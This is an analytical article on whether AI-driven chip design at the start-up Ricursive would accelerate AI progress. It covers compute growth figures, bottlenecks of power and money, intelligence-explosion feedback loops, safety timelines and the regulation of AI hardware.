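Dividing total growth by the growth in chips, power or money shows how much came from improvement in the chips and systems. The table shows this calculation for Google's TPUs over one quarter, using Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, shipped 65% more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and their combined computing power doubled.

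| What grew | Total growth | Growth in quantity | Remaining improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI supercomputers, per chip | 2.5× a year | 1.6× | 1.56× |
| Leading AI supercomputers, per watt | 2.5× a year | 2.0× | 1.25× |
| Leading AI supercomputers, per dollar | 2.5× a year | 2.0× | 1.25× |
| Broadcom's TPU shipments, per chip | 2.0× in one quarter | 1.65× | 1.21× |

Better chips therefore account for about half of the supercomputers' growth if improvement is measured per chip, but only about a quarter if it is measured per unit of power or money. The shares differ because chips have improved partly by getting bigger and using more power. (The shares are calculated using logarithms because the gains multiply.)

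Design accounts for only part of that improvement. Factories have also fitted more transistors onto each chip, and packaging plants have connected more silicon and faster memory. Epoch's figures don't separate these causes, which is hard to do because a new architecture often depends on the extra transistors.

The figures can still be used to estimate a rough limit on how much fresher designs could add. If all of the 1.56-fold yearly improvement per chip came from design, 23 extra months of knowledge would make a chip about 2.3 times as good (1.56 to the power of 23/12). AI companies' computing grows 2.5-fold a year, so they get the same increase in about 11 months anyway. If half of the improvement came from design, the gain would be about 1.5-fold, which is less than six months of growth.

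This limit applies if AI designs chips about as well as people do, only faster. Ricursive is betting that AI will find much better designs, and there is some evidence that good design matters more than these figures suggest. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The extra factor of about 1.8 reflects chips better suited to the work, for example with faster memory and connections. Some of that improvement comes from chip design and some from the memory makers.

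OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is another good sign for Ricursive. Shan and colleagues write that it beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they could test on several leading open models, and they credit OpenAI's close matching of hardware and software. That supports Goldie's argument for designing chips and models together. But OpenAI developed the chip with experienced engineers and Broadcom's help on a 16-month schedule, so it is weaker evidence that design time needs to be cut to weeks.

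### What limits AI computing now?

If design were the main bottleneck, companies would be short of good designs to build. They seem to be shorter of power and money.

Artificial Analysis writes that available power and the cost of energy increasingly constrain AI capacity. This is plausible, since AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Better chip design can help, because a data centre with a fixed power supply can do more work if its chips are more efficient.

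Money is becoming a limit even for the largest companies. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash their operations generate in the third quarter. From then on, they would have to borrow, raise money or use savings to keep expanding at that rate.

Design costs are a small part of this spending. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Sequoia puts the cost of a 3-nanometre design at up to $650 million. At that price, Anthropic's spending for the quarter would pay for about 15 designs. Cheaper design would therefore save the biggest buyers very little. A chip that made Anthropic's computing 10% cheaper would save it about $1 billion every quarter, which is more than the cost of designing the chip.

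Factories, memory and packaging can each hold up supply, because a finished AI chip needs all of them. Easing one limit raises the total only until it reaches the next limit. Suppose that in one year there are enough wafers for 10 million chips, enough packaging for 9 million, enough memory for 8 million and enough power for 7 million. Only 7 million chips can go into use. A new design that needs 20% less power per chip raises the power limit to 8.75 million, but there is still only enough memory for 8 million, so the total rises by 14% instead of the 25% that the power savings alone would allow.

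The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. There are signs of a further slowdown, which could be a lull before Nvidia's next chips, called Rubin, arrive in large numbers. If so, faster chip design could shorten such lulls, provided that factories were ready to make the new chips.

Hardware limits AI, but chip design is probably one of several limits and not the main one. This could change if power stays scarce while factories catch up. Efficient designs would then become more valuable, since they would be one of the few ways to get more computing from the same amount of power.

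### Three feedback loops

The AI-chip loop is only one way AI could speed up its own development. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three loops. The paper is by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill of Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI.

In the software loop, AI finds better ways to train and run models on existing chips. In the chip-technology loop, AI improves the chips themselves, including how factories make them. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more factories and make more chips. Ricursive would speed up the design part of the chip-technology loop.

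The loops differ mainly in how long an improvement takes to have an effect. A company can use a better training method in its next run. A better chip must first be manufactured and installed, and expanding production requires new factories and equipment. Forethought therefore expects software to accelerate first and the hardware loops to start more gradually. It also argues that the hardware loops could eventually become very fast, even if software progress stalls.

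Forethought estimates that the three loops together could raise effective computing power, which counts better software as well as more and better chips, by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before reaching physical limits. At 2.5-fold growth a year, even 20 would take about 50 years. The estimate is therefore little help in predicting the next decade, except that it implies physical limits won't stop the growth soon. Power, money and factories could still slow it long before it reaches those limits.

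Critics doubt that the loops will be so strong. *The AI explosion might never happen* responds to Davidson's earlier model, which predicted that AI would help with research, including chip design, somewhat before it transformed the wider economy. The paper considers the two views mostly compatible but expects self-improvement to have less effect and acceleration to be slower.

There is now direct evidence about the software loop. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is sceptical of recursive self-improvement but reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models improved as much in one year as they would have in about two at the earlier pace, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. On those figures, Anthropic would have made about 1.2 years of progress without the extra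 help, so AI made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast. METR says this is very uncertain, and Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence.

The software loop therefore already works to some extent, but no company has yet shown a complete cycle of the chip loop. AI has improved parts of Jalapeño, but OpenAI hasn't shown that a model trained on Jalapeño then designed a better chip. The chip is built for inference, so it may instead help by running the AI agents that do the research.

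Fast software progress could make Ricursive's work less important or more important. If AI companies can double their models' efficiency several times while a chip is in production, hardware matters less. But AI research also needs computing power for experiments and for the agents that run them. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. If that demand keeps growing, a chip shortage could slow software progress, and hardware improvements would be worth more.

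Schmidhuber (2026) has worked on self-improving AI for decades. In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, he argues that software is enough for a practical version, but that the full version will also need hardware that improves itself in the physical world. Ricursive automates the design of that hardware, which is a necessary step, but it doesn't build or run the machines that would make it.

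### Would there be less time to make AI safe?

The main safety argument against faster chips is that they bring powerful AI closer without giving researchers more time to learn how to control it. More computing power speeds up some safety work, but it does little to speed up writing laws, testing systems in real use or reaching agreements between countries. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down and cited recursive self-improvement as one reason.

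How much time would be lost depends on whether chips improve once or keep improving faster. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 100 times today's computing. At 2.5-fold growth a year, reaching it would take about five years. If better design doubled efficiency once, it would take about nine months less. If better design permanently raised the growth rate to threefold a year, it would take about ten months less, and the reduction would be larger for capabilities that need more computing.

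Ricursive's own effect would be smaller because other companies are working on the same thing. OpenAI and Synopsys are developing their chip-design model, and Huxiu reports that Anthropic is hiring a team to develop custom chips. If Ricursive stopped, AI would still improve chip design, but somewhat later.

The chip loop is also arguably safer than the software loop, because governments can inspect the factories and data centres that chips move through, and each turn of the loop takes many months. A software improvement can spread through a company's computers in a day without anyone outside noticing. But this is a reason to prefer the chip loop only if hardware progress replaces some software progress, and it is more likely to add to it.

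The benefits of efficient chips are clearer. They lower the cost of running AI and make new uses possible in devices with limited power, such as hearing aids, which Goldie mentions on the podcast. More efficient computing could also let safety researchers with small budgets run experiments that only large companies can afford today.

Faster chip design probably won't reduce AI's total energy use, at least while power limits how much computing data centres can do. If a data centre replaces its chips with ones that do 1.7 times as much work per watt, its owner can either cut power use by 41% or do 70% more work. Because demand is growing so quickly, most owners will choose more work.

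### What would many custom chips do to rules on AI hardware?

Governments that want to control AI can try to control the chips, because chips are easier to count than programs. This is fairly simple at the moment because a regulator needs to understand only three companies' products to understand most of the market. Nvidia's chips provide more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's provide most of the rest, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data.

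Ricursive wants a "Cambrian explosion" of custom chips, named after the period when many new kinds of animals appeared. If hundreds of companies had their own chips, a list of controlled products would quickly go out of date. Rules can use performance limits instead, as US export controls mostly do, but specialised chips make performance harder to define. For example, Epoch AI's figures show raw computing growing 2.6-fold in a year while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. A regulator who counted only raw computing would have underestimated the growth in that capacity.

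Chips are already becoming more varied without Ricursive. Etched, a start-up valued at $10.3 billion, makes chips that can run models but not train them (Udinmwen, 2026, *Etched lands SK Hynix investment after betting on custom AI inference chips*). Taalas goes further and builds a single model permanently into each chip. AMD is buying Taalas for $2.9 billion (Kostanic, 2026, *Inside AMD’s $2.9B Deal for CEE Co-Founded Taalas*).

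These two examples would need different rules from ordinary GPUs. A chip that can run only one model can't be used to train a more dangerous one, so a government might reasonably control it less strictly. But if the model turns out to have a serious flaw, its developer can't correct the part fixed in the silicon. The owner would have to replace the chip or add a filter around it.

Regulating hardware would still be possible with more chip designs, because a small number of advanced factories would still make the chips. A "designless" company needs a manufacturer just as Nvidia does. Regulators could require the factories to report what they make and for whom. They could also watch the owners of large data centres, since five companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

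Ricursive could become a useful place to apply such rules. If one platform designed chips for hundreds of customers, it could build the same security features into all of them, such as a way to confirm which country a chip is in. It could also refuse customers who want chips for dangerous purposes. That would work only if most custom chips came from a few platforms whose owners cooperated.

### What has Ricursive said about safety?

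Ricursive has said very little about safety in public. In its two funding announcements, the company names superintelligence as a goal but doesn't mention risks or explain how anyone would control such a system. It released Ripple as a step towards "closing the loop between models and the hardware", again without discussing the dangers.

The founders came closest to making a statement when Sequoia's hosts asked them what a world with human-level AI would look like. Goldie said, "maybe we can all take a vacation". Mirhoseini said she was very optimistic, and that with care the economic value could reach everyone. Neither founder discussed what would happen if the AI did something its developers didn't want.

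This was a friendly interview with an investor, so it may not reflect everything the founders think. Both have also worked at Anthropic, where safety is a central subject. But a company that plans to speed up the path to superintelligence should explain when it would slow down or stop. Ricursive could start by saying which customers it would refuse, how it tests its internal model, and what it would do if the loop sped up faster than expected.
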